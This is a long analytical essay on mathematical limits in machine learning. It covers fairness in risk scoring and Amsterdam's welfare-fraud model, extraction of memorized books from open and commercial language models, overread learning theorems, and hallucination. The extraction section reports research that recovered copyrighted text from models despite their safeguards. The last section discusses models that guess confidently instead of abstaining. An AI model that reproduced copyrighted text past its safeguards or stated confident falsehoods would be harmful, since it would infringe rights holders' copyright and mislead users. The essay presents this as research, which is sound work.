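In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated Dressel and Farid's experiment, in which untrained participants learned after every guess whether it was right, and got nearly the same result. Judges rarely get such feedback. When participants had no feedback and more information about each person, they did much worse than risk tools. In data from one southwestern state, the half of offenders whom participants considered riskiest included 58 percent of those who later returned to prison. For the risk tool used there, the riskiest half included 74 percent.

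These experiments suggest that replacing the score with human judgement does not avoid the conflict the theorem describes, since people made similarly unequal errors. They also suggest that adding more questions of the usual kind had not made arrests predictable enough to make the conflict small. They do not show that better prediction is impossible, because a simple formula can match a mediocre tool without being close to the best one.

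### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, when the theorem's lessons were already available. The model was meant to take over from caseworkers the job of choosing which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank records or visit a home unannounced, and more than half of investigations found nothing wrong. The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, using 15 features that excluded gender, nationality and age.

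Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how officials chose equal false positive shares from several fairness criteria. Under this criterion, the same proportion of all applicants in each group should face a needless investigation. The officials decided against requiring flags to be equally reliable across groups because they thought this measured the model's efficiency rather than the burden on vulnerable people.

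This criterion is subject to the same conflict. Multiplying both sides of the identity by 1 − p gives

false positive share = p × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR),

so two groups with different base rates cannot have equal false positive shares, equally reliable flags and equal shares of missed cases, unless the tool makes no wrong flags or catches nobody. In the figures Lighthouse published for the first model, 17.7 percent of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7 percent of Dutch ones got a wrong flag, a ratio of 1.29. The same figures imply that investigators considered 60 percent of the non-Dutch applications and 47 percent of the Dutch ones worth investigating, a ratio of 1.27. Nearly all of the disparity therefore corresponds to a difference in base rates. But the base rates came from officials' judgements, which the city admitted were partly subjective.

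The city corrected the model by reweighting its training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western nationality. It did the reverse for cases that had not deserved it. Applicants with a non-Western nationality had been almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged, and this difference nearly disappeared. But the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the reliability of a flag grew substantially.

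The theorem explains this part of the story. Lighthouse goes further, stating that reducing one kind of bias will always increase another. That is true of a method that only redistributes errors, but a more accurate model could have reduced several gaps at once. Reweighting also made wrong flags more unequal between full-time parents and other applicants, which Lighthouse counts among the unavoidable trade-offs. The fairness theorems do not imply that this was unavoidable, because they concern several criteria applied to the same groups. The city had corrected only for nationality and, by its own account, never checked whether applicants had children.

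### What went wrong in the live pilot

In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. This time, Dutch applicants were more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22 percent more likely than men. The model also sent more people to investigators than before, and Lighthouse found it hardly better than caseworkers at picking the right people to investigate.

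The theorem does not explain this reversal, because it rules out meeting several criteria at once, and here a single criterion held on the test data but failed on new applicants. Lighthouse points to a mismatch that existed from the start between the training data, in which more than half of the cases had deserved investigation, and the old process, which flagged only about 7 percent of welfare recipients. The model's cut-off was therefore probably too low. A higher one would have led to fewer investigations but might not have reduced the reversed bias, whose cause remains unclear.

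Chance may also have contributed. Suppose the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women. If the model treated both the same, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in six. On openresearch.amsterdam, the city gives a more favourable account than Lighthouse does. It reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive.

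Rutger Groot Wassink, the Amsterdam official in charge of social affairs, ended the project in November 2023 because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination, although staff had wanted another year of testing. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review story republished by the Pulitzer Center, reports that the project had cost about €500,000. It also reports that the city went back to using caseworkers, who by the city's own analysis were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The case is good evidence that the theorem forces a choice of criterion, but it does little to show that the theorem makes such projects fail.

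### The criteria other institutions use

Some institutions regulate a score's inputs instead of its errors. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organization that advises government ministries, has concluded that officials should use algorithms to profile welfare recipients only under strict conditions, and only if the systems avoid protected characteristics such as gender. This kind of rule is easy to check, but it does not equalize outcomes, as Amsterdam's first model showed.

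Excluding sex from a risk score can also make the score less accurate for the people the exclusion is meant to protect. In Broward County, 47.5 percent of the women whom COMPAS rated high risk were arrested again within two years, compared with 61.2 percent of the men. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but the county did not use it. A score that ignores sex can therefore overstate the danger that women pose, and correcting this requires taking sex into account.

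American courts apply a different test when an expert testifies about a defendant's risk. *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* (2026) explains that Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires such testimony to help the judge or jury, and a court may exclude it if laypeople could make the same assessment alone. Dressel and Farid's study is relevant to whether a risk tool provides that help. A tool could pass this test and still have very different error rates for different groups, because the test compares experts with laypeople, not groups of defendants with each other.

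A French court may have to address the question more directly, because in 2025 campaigners were suing the national welfare authority over an algorithm that they said discriminated against poor applicants and people with disabilities. The authority told Lighthouse that it had never audited the model for bias, so there was no official measurement of it.

### A political choice, or the wrong question

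Many participants in these disputes regard the choice of criterion as political or ethical. Corbett-Davies et al. (2016) wrote that a "subtle ethical question" lay at the heart of the COMPAS dispute. On this view, the theorem is useful because it prevents a company or a city from presenting one criterion as neutral, and people who answer to the public should then choose the criterion. That did not happen in Amsterdam, where Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, learned of Smart Check only in the month its pilot was due to begin, years after officials had started work on it. IJmker thought the city's many protocols had obscured questions such as what bias is and when profiling is justified.

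Critics of risk scoring think that debating fairness criteria distracts from deciding whether to score people at all. Amsterdam's Participation Council, an advisory body that included welfare recipients, asked the city to stop in March 2022, before any pilot. It argued that checking everyone was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, 30 of every 1,000 applications would be fraudulent. A tool that caught 60 percent of these and wrongly flagged 20 percent of the rest would find 18 cases of fraud and send 194 honest applicants to an investigator. Spreading those 194 evenly across groups would meet the city's criterion, but all of them would still be investigated.

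In Cursor's 2026 article *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, fairness researcher Hilde Weerts argued for addressing the causes of discrimination instead of adding a technical correction afterwards. Weerts suggested that preventing fraud might be better than detecting it, but found it difficult to say whether governments should give up such algorithms altogether.

The strongest reply is that without a score, people still make the decision. Flores and colleagues feared that the attack on COMPAS would delay reforms that could reduce imprisonment, and Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why Amsterdam held the model to a higher standard than its caseworkers. This reply holds only where someone must make the decision anyway. A court must release or detain each defendant, but a city can choose how many welfare applicants to investigate, and how intrusively.

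Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam and opposed Smart Check, asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Such a tool would also make unequal errors if base rates differed between groups, but a false positive would mean an unnecessary letter instead of a visit from an investigator.

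## Training text recovered from released language models

Feldman's definition of memorization compares a model trained on an example with one trained without it. Outsiders cannot make this comparison for a released language model, because they cannot retrain it and often do not know what text its developer trained it on. Instead, they try to get the model to reproduce its training text, a method called extraction.

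### Telling memorization from a good guess

A capable model can complete many short phrases correctly because they are predictable. To rule this out, researchers split a passage in two, give the model the first part and calculate the probability that it would produce the second part exactly. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, so the probability of a continuation y₁, …, yₙ after a prompt x is

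P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

This product shrinks quickly with length. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 50 percent, the model would produce the whole continuation about once in a quadrillion attempts. Even at 90 percent per token, it would do so about once in 200 attempts. A model that often reproduces 50 tokens of distinctive prose must assign nearly every token a probability close to 100 percent, which is hard to explain without memorization. Fifty tokens, or about 37 words, is the usual minimum in this research.

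Text from after a model's training provides a control, since the model cannot have memorized it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg et al., 2026) tested OLMo 2, a model with public training data, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training period and 5,000 later ones. The model was given 50 tokens and completed the next 10 exactly for 7.5 percent of the older passages and about 1.8 percent of the newer ones. Roughly a quarter of the apparent recall was therefore ordinary prediction. For the next 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74 percent for the older passages and at most 0.04 percent for the newer ones.

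The same control identifies methods that would work on any text. One such method searches for a short prompt that makes a model output a chosen quotation. It worked on a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but it also worked on a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained.

These details matter because lawyers cite the research. A 2026 paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, reported that commercial models could reproduce up to 85 to 90 percent of some books after fine-tuning. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that the measurement behind this figure is invalid. It counted matches of only five words, found anywhere in the book. The prompts contained detailed summaries, and the team generated about a hundred times as much text as each book contains. The team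 discounted phrases that also appeared in the prompt but ran no control to show how many remaining matches were coincidences. Cooper, who co-wrote several of the studies described here, accepts that the team also recovered some passages of hundreds of consecutive words.

### From GPT-2 to whole novels

In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that outsiders could recover training text from GPT-2. According to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), they extracted hundreds of word-for-word sequences, including rare and sensitive ones. Later work found that models recall more training text when the model is larger, the text appears more often in the training data, or the prompt is longer. In one model, the recoverable share of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5 percent with 50-token prompts to nearly 80 percent with 800-token prompts.

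That last result comes from Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, who measured recall book by book. They tested 14 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 200 books from Books3, an unauthorized collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers had used for training. They chose half at random and half deliberately; the deliberate half included popular titles and books by authors suing Meta. They counted a 50-token passage as extracted if the model, given the 50 tokens before it, had at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of reproducing it exactly.

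By this measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 96 percent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. Given the first few words of the Harry Potter book, it generated a nearly exact copy of the whole novel. But for most of the 200 books, less than 2 percent of the text was recoverable, and the success rate for random passages from Books3 was about 0.6 percent. In a novel published in 2025, only the copyright notice and popular quotations had a probability above one in a quadrillion.

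For each of three models, the table shows how much of two books the model would reproduce at least once in a hundred attempts. Their developers had trained all three on Books3. Richard Kadrey, who wrote *Sandman Slim*, was one of the plaintiffs against Meta.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
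| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Larger models generally memorized more, which may explain Pythia's low figure. But the two Llama models are about the same size, so the difference between them must come from something else in their training.

Extraction also misses much of what a model has stored. For several books, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues set a lower probability cut-off for memorization by using a newer book by the same author as a control. After they removed quotations from older works, no passage in the newer books had a probability above 10⁻²¹. At a thousand attempts a second, generating a passage with that probability would take, on average, more than twice the age of the universe. Measured against the control for *The Da Vinci Code*, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5 percent of the book, but it would reliably reproduce only 12.3 percent word for word within 100,000 attempts per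 passage.

### Recall from commercial models

Companies that sell access to their models add safeguards against reproducing copyrighted text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four such models in August and September 2025. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the original almost exactly. The table gives their results for the first Harry Potter book.

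| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage, in words |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 |

Each row describes one run, with settings chosen separately for each model, so the figures can't be used to rank the models by risk. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced more than 94 percent of four books (Harry Potter, *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*), but most experiments on copyrighted books recovered 10 percent or less. All four models failed on *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel published in July 2025, after they were trained.

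Safeguards reduced recall but did not prevent it. GPT-4.1 reproduced about 3,200 words of Harry Potter before refusing to continue past the first chapter. Ahmed and colleagues point out that a model that refuses may still have memorized the rest. Low recall from a commercial model can therefore mean that it memorized little or that its safeguards worked well.

### Whether the models had to memorize these texts

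The books that models reproduce most fully are famous and often quoted in other texts. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues found that the seven largest models they tested had all memorized the same two parts of *Beloved*, both containing quotations that many websites repeat. They also tested Phi 4, which Microsoft had not trained on whole copyrighted books. It reproduced text from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* in only four places, where Coates quotes widely copied passages such as verses from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. No model reproduced much of the play *M. Butterfly*, although it is also famous.

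The long-tail theorem, by contrast, concerns examples that a learner sees once. Under its definition of memorization, a model may not have memorized a much-repeated text even though the text can be extracted from it. Suppose a training set contains 500 copies of a page from Harry Potter. If the developer removes one copy and retrains, the model will recite the page just as well, so by Feldman's definition it has memorized none of the copies individually. Conversely, if a model knows a fact only because of one web page, that counts as memorization in Feldman's sense, even if the model cannot repeat a sentence of the page.

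Extraction therefore shows that memorization is common in released models, but it is weak evidence that the memorization was unavoidable. Storing a passage that many pages quote helps a model predict later quotations of it. But this benefit comes from repetition, and in earlier experiments, removing repeated text from training data greatly reduced copying without making models worse at predicting new text overall.

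Differences between models also suggest that some of this recall was avoidable. Llama 3.1 70B memorized 49.1 percent of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, compared with 3.9 percent for DeepSeek V1 67B and 5.8 percent for Qwen 2.5 72B, which are about the same size. However, the developers of DeepSeek and Qwen have not disclosed whether they trained on Books3, so their models may have been trained only on excerpts. The comparison also does not include the three models' accuracy at other tasks.

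A stronger comparison would use two models trained on the same copies of a book. If they were equally accurate on new text, including questions about rare facts, but only one could recite the book, then that accuracy would not depend on being able to recite it. This still would not test the theorem, because under the theorem a model can discard the wording of a famous book without losing accuracy.

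Testing the theorem requires passages that occur only once. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) adapts Feldman's definition of memorization to measure a model's performance on a passage instead of its chance of giving the right label. Researchers could train many language models on random parts of a dataset, as Feldman and Zhang did with photographs, and calculate this memorization score for passages without duplicates. They would then check whether training on each passage improved predictions on separate text about the same rare subject. If high-scoring passages did not improve these predictions, memorizing them would not have made the models more accurate on new text.

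Even a clear benefit would show only that memorization helped the models in the experiment. To test whether memorization is necessary, researchers would also have to limit the influence of single passages by several methods and measure accuracy on facts that occur once. The theorem predicts a minimum loss of accuracy that no such method can avoid. If a method kept the influence of every passage low and still matched an unrestricted model on those facts, it would show that the theorem's conditions do not hold for that data. Private training comes closest to this experiment, but existing methods lose far more accuracy than the predicted minimum, so their results do not show whether that minimum exists.

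### What courts counted as a stored copy

Courts have had to decide whether a model that has memorized a work contains a copy of it. In the first two US decisions on training language models, the judges held that training can be fair use, a defence to copyright infringement. Ahmed and colleagues note that the judges in both cases found no compelling evidence that the models could output copies of the plaintiffs' works.

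On November 4, 2025, the High Court in London ruled on a claim by the photo agency Getty Images that the image generator Stable Diffusion was itself an "infringing copy" that its developer, Stability AI, had brought into the UK. According to Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025), Getty did not argue that the model's parameters contained its photographs. It argued that the model was an infringing copy because making the parameters would have infringed its copyright if Stability had done so in the UK. The court disagreed, holding that an infringing copy has to be a copy. It found that the parameters had never contained or stored Getty's works (Adde, *Getty Images v Stability AI*, 2026).

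A week later, the Regional Court of Munich I reached the opposite result about OpenAI's language models. GEMA, the German collecting society for music rights, had sued over the lyrics of nine songs. It argued that the chatbot reproduced large parts of them word for word in response to simple questions, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). The court held that both storing the lyrics in the parameters and reproducing them in answers infringed copyright, as CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* explains. It also rejected OpenAI's defence that an exception for text and data mining covered memorization. The evidence resembled what researchers use. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* quotes a statement that the probabilities of the memorized tokens were "often close to 100%".

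The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. GEMA offered evidence that a model could reproduce particular works, while Getty relied on a legal argument that did not require such evidence. The tests on books also show that a model can memorize some works and not others, so a finding about nine lyrics does not establish how much of any other work the same model stored.

Both cases are under appeal. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025 (MME, 2026), and its appeal was still pending at the end of July 2026 (*KI-Urteil*, 2026). In London, the High Court allowed Getty to appeal because the issue had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" (Tobitt, 2025), and Getty was due to argue its case before the Court of Appeal in November 2026. In July 2026, the Munich chamber that heard the OpenAI case ruled against Suno, which sells an AI music generator, over six songs, including "Daddy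 Cool" and "Forever Young", though that ruling was not final. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *KI und Urheberrechte* reports the reasoning of the presiding judge, Elke Schwager, that if songs go into training and come out recognizable, copyright cannot disappear in between.

The Munich court accepted that developers cannot easily remove training data from a finished model, but it required OpenAI to prevent further infringement. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that companies may need output filters, licences or retraining. A filter can stop a chatbot from reciting a song, but it does not remove the stored copy, which the court also held to be an infringement. A company could not use the long-tail theorem to argue that storing well-known lyrics was unavoidable, because the theorem covers only examples that appear once and such lyrics appear on many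 websites.

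## Comparison with theorems that were overread

The theorems on fairness, preferences, robustness, memorization and attribution all describe conflicts that designers encountered, some much more clearly than others. Three older theorems about learning are also correct, but people drew conclusions from them that their conditions did not support. Comparing the two groups may show what makes a theorem constrain real systems.

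### Three overread theorems

In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) analysed the perceptron, an early neural network that compares a weighted sum of its units' outputs with a threshold. Each unit takes its input from part of a picture. They proved that if every unit covers only a small region, the network cannot determine whether a figure is all in one piece. Their proof starts with a long figure in two pieces. A change at either end would join the pieces, but making both changes would leave two pieces again. For the network to be correct, each change alone must raise the sum above the threshold. Since no unit covers both ends, the two changes together raise the sum even further, and the network wrongly classifies the figure as a single piece. Another theorem showed that a perceptron can determine whether the number of black points is odd or even only if some unit covers every point.

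Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, recalled that people read *Perceptrons* (1969) as proof that the neural network approach was dead, although it had shown "something much less than this". The book encouraged that reading with its "intuitive judgement" that networks with more layers would be "sterile". In the 1980s researchers trained such networks successfully. One learned in 2,232 training steps to tell whether two inputs differed, which a single-layer network cannot do. Neural networks also declined for reasons other than the book. A leading group at the Stanford Research Institute had switched to robotics by about 1966, after its funding ran out and it failed to find a way to train several layers.

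In 1967 E. Mark Gold studied a learner that sees only correct sentences and must eventually settle on the right language. Gold proved that no learner can do this for every language in a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one. In the proof, an adversary repeats a few sentences from the infinite language until the learner guesses the finite language made up of just those sentences. The adversary then adds another sentence from the infinite language and repeats the process. Either the learner fails to identify one of these finite languages, or it keeps changing its guess forever and never settles on the infinite one. Many linguists and philosophers cited this as evidence that children must be born knowing much of grammar. Gold had been more cautious, suggesting that human languages might form a smaller class, or that children might receive unrecognized corrections.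 Language models have since learned to write grammatically from ordinary text. This is consistent with the theorem, which rules out only exact identification of a language, something the models do not achieve. In 2024 Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved that in Gold's setting, a learner that only has to produce new valid sentences can succeed for any countable list of infinite languages.

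The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s, partly with William Macready, concern learning and optimization in general. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with someone who predicts each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty. Since the oatmeal is either tasty or not, three mornings have eight possible histories. Every prediction method is right three times in one history, twice in three histories, once in three histories, and never in the last. If all eight histories are equally likely, every method is right half the time on average.

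Wolpert's early summary of the no free lunch theorems was that "all learning algorithms are equivalent". Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) write in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that people regularly cite the theorems to argue that each problem needs a specially designed method. The field moved in the opposite direction, and one network design, the transformer, now handles images, speech and text. Goldblum and colleagues found that networks designed for photographs could learn from tables of advertising clicks and flight delays.

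The error was to treat all conceivable datasets as equally likely. Almost all of them are noise. At most about one in 500,000 random bit strings can be compressed by 20 bits or more, whereas real datasets compress well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that the uniform assumption means assuming that learning is impossible. Under that assumption, after two bland breakfasts the third is still equally likely to be tasty or bland. Igel and Toussaint show in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that when all problems in a set are equally likely, every optimization method does equally well if and only if shuffling the values in any of the problems always produces another problem in the set. Problems in which nearby points have similar values don't meet this condition, because shuffling destroys the similarity.

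In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) denies that the theorems give a reason to assume a uniform distribution over problems. He adds that showing that real problems are unevenly distributed is not enough, because a method must also suit the problems that occur. The valid lesson of the theorems is that every learner needs some assumption about its data.

### Five possible differences

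The table compares the two groups on five questions. The robustness row refers to Tsipras and colleagues' theorem.

| Theorem | Does it limit a goal people hold? | Do its conditions hold in practice? | Does the limit survive approximation? | Does it give the cost of escape? | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair risk scores | Yes | Yes | Yes, if base rates are far apart | Yes | Information |
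| Inferring preferences | Yes | Only if the observer assumes nothing about mistakes | Yes | No | Information |
| Accuracy and robustness | Yes | Unsettled | Yes | Yes | Information |
| Memorizing rare cases | Yes | Largely, for images | Yes | Yes | Information |
| Feature attribution | Only for some methods | Yes | Yes | Yes | Information |
| Perceptrons | No, one architecture | Yes | Yes, for odd or even | Yes | What a network can represent |
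| Gold | No, exact identification | No | No | No | Information |
| No free lunch | No, success on every problem | No | Yes | Yes | Information |

The theorems that constrained real systems are best told apart from the overread ones by whether people want what the theorem rules out. It also matters whether another method avoids the limit. Designers escaped the limit on perceptrons by adding a layer, but no change of architecture gives an imperfect risk score both calibration and equal error rates when base rates differ. Gold's theorem and the no-free-lunch theorems cover every possible method, but they don't matter in practice because nobody needs to identify a language exactly or succeed on random noise. The attribution theorem is a less clear case of a real constraint, because it limits only complete and linear methods, and an engineer can query the model instead. The fairness theorems count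 as real constraints only if fairness requires equal error rates, which Hedden denies.

Whether a theorem's conditions hold in practice matters almost as much. Base rates differed in Broward County, and photograph collections contain many rare cases, but real data do not consist of equally likely random labels. The perceptron theorem is an exception, because its conditions held for real single-layer machines and people overread it anyway. The robustness theorem is a partial exception in the other direction, because experiments fit its assumption that the last few points of accuracy depend on fragile features but have not established it.

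Whether a theorem still holds when approximate answers are allowed does not clearly separate the theorems that constrained real systems from those that were overread. Gold's limit largely disappears if sentences arrive at random and the learner may make small errors. But other overread results still hold. Under a uniform distribution over target functions, no method does even slightly better than chance on average, and a perceptron whose units each see a few points does little better than guessing whether a large picture has an odd number of black points.

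The penalty for escaping a theorem's limits is no better a guide. Minsky and Papert calculated that on a grid of 100 by 100 points, some units would need input from many hundreds of points to determine whether a figure is in one piece. Under the no-free-lunch theorems, a method that gains on some problems must lose equally on others, but those losses fall on problems that hardly ever arise. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, by contrast, does not show how bad the results of a wrong assumption about people's mistakes would be.

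Most of the theorems in both groups concern information, so that question does not separate the groups either. It does identify theorems that depend on unproved assumptions about computation, which carry a different risk because those assumptions could be false. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Lance Fortnow expected that nobody would soon disprove several such assumptions, including the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which was disproved ten years later.

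### A no-free-lunch theorem about preferences

The theorem on preferences is the hardest case for this comparison, because Armstrong and Mindermann themselves describe it as a no-free-lunch result. Like Wolpert's theorems, it shows that almost nothing follows from very weak assumptions. If favoring simple explanations answers Wolpert's theorems, one might expect it to answer this one too.

It works for prediction because later observations correct the learner. Suppose the oatmeal follows a fixed rule. The learner gives each possible rule a starting weight that halves with every extra bit needed to write the rule down, so that the weights add up to at most 1. Each morning it makes the prediction with the most total weight behind it, then discards the rules that were wrong. Every mistake removes at least half of the remaining weight. If the true rule takes 20 bits to write down, it starts with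 a weight of 2⁻²⁰, so the learner can make at most 20 mistakes, however many mornings follow. If the true rule is more complicated, the learner makes more mistakes but still finds it.

Now suppose the learner watches someone who eats oatmeal every day and tries to infer what they want. The person might like oatmeal and choose what they like, or dislike it and always choose what they dislike. Both explanations predict the same breakfast every morning, so thirty years of watching leaves their relative weights unchanged. The starting weights hardly help, because the second explanation is barely longer than the first. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer can already predict the person's behaviour perfectly, so it learns nothing from further watching. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that no description of what is the case establishes what ought to be.

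A learner with the wrong explanation would predict correctly but serve the person badly. Complaints would help only if the learner assumed they were sincere.

Designers need an assumption both to make predictions and to infer preferences. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that this is normal, since many standard learning methods take a model as well as data and have guarantees relative to that model. An engineer can test a predictive model on new data and replace it if it does badly, but a program that infers preferences can pass every such test and still be wrong about them, as the best predictor in Shah and colleagues' simulation was.

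### Hindsight, and overreading the theorems that bind

Which of these theorems mattered was already known, so it is easy to find a difference between them afterwards. With only eight theorems, this is a serious problem. If the answers to five yes-or-no questions were coin tosses, there would be about one chance in six that at least one question sorted the theorems correctly with no more than one exception. Several answers in the table also required judgement. The comparison is therefore more useful for suggesting what to check in a new theorem than for proving what makes a theorem constrain real systems.

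However, people could see some of the mismatches at the time. In 1970 H. D. Block, a colleague of the perceptron's inventor Frank Rosenblatt, objected that perceptron researchers were mainly interested in networks with several layers, which the theorems did not cover. He could see this without knowing that anyone would learn to train such networks. Gold's own paper listed conditions that might not hold for children.

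The sceptic could also point out that people overread the binding theorems. Examples include ProPublica's headline about "mathematically inevitable" bias and the claim that adversarial examples are inevitable, which the theorems support only for highly concentrated data.

This objection is correct, and it means that overreading is a fault in the conclusion drawn from a theorem rather than in the theorem itself. A theorem can constrain the systems that meet its conditions and still be irrelevant to a broader claim. Even the limits on perceptrons still hold for the machines that Minsky and Papert described, and designers avoid those limits by building different machines.

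### Must language models state falsehoods?

Language models sometimes state falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates. The researchers also proved a lower limit on such errors for base models, which have learned to imitate a large body of text but have not yet been trained to act as assistants.

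The proof turns the model into a judge of other statements. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. A test mixes equal numbers of valid statements from the training distribution and random errors, and the judge accepts a statement if the model would produce it with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. If the judge is wrong on a share m of the test, then

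share of the model's output that is false ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model and the training text produce statements that the judge accepts.

The judge can fail in two ways, and each implies false output:

- It may accept errors. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so if the judge accepts a tenth of all errors, those errors make up at least a tenth of the model's output.
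- It may reject valid text. A calibrated model produces rejected statements about as often as the training text does. But each rejected statement has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so valid ones can make up at most |V|/|E| of the output, and the rest must be errors.

The two failure rates add up to 2m, which gives the formula.

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the limit is close to the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. This share estimates the chance that the next question is about a fact the model has never seen, an idea from Alan Turing. If this share is 20 percent and there are a billion training examples, a perfectly calibrated base model gets at least about 19 percent of answers wrong. With a million examples, the guaranteed minimum is only about 8 percent. Memorizing every fact that appears once would not remove these errors, because they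 concern facts that never appeared in the training data.

Kalai and Santosh Vempala had proved an earlier version of the theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), but that version did not allow for answers such as "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues reject other writers' conclusion that hallucination is inevitable for language models in general. A program that looked up a fixed set of questions in a database, used a calculator for sums and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate. The theorem does not rule out such a program, because it would be badly calibrated, giving "I don't know" as an answer far more often than such answers appear in the training text.

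On the five questions, the theorem looks binding for base models:

- *Goal.* Developers do train base models to match text, but users want a truthful assistant, which the theorem does not rule out.
- *Conditions.* Base models are often well calibrated, as GPT-4 was before reinforcement learning, and many facts appear only once.
- *Approximation.* The limit falls gradually as calibration worsens.
- *Cost.* Each percentage point removed from the minimum error requires at least one more point of miscalibration, which a model can supply by abstaining.
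- *Kind of limit.* The missing facts are missing information, so a model that can search for them may not have to guess.

The same paper contains a limit of the perceptron type. A model that uses only the previous two words cannot determine whether "completely out of" should lead to "her mind" or "his mind", so it is wrong at least half the time on a test with equal numbers of each. Models that use more of the sentence avoid this limit, but they still cannot determine a birthday that was never in their training data.

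Results from finished assistants show how much abstaining can help. In a post accompanying the paper, OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be difficult.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model made about a third as many errors and gave almost as many right answers, but left half the questions unanswered. These figures count against the claim that an assistant must keep a base model's error rate, but they do not test the theorem, because both models had been trained further after the base stage. The problem remained in September 2026, when *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* examined why language models, including ten small open ones, answer when they should abstain.

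Kalai and colleagues blame much of the remaining problem on how developers grade models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can only help. By that standard, o4-mini beats GPT-5-thinking-mini by 24 points to 22. If each wrong answer lost a point, o4-mini would score −51 and GPT-5-thinking-mini −4. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, so that guessing raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right exceeds t. At a threshold of 90 percent, a wrong answer would lose nine points.
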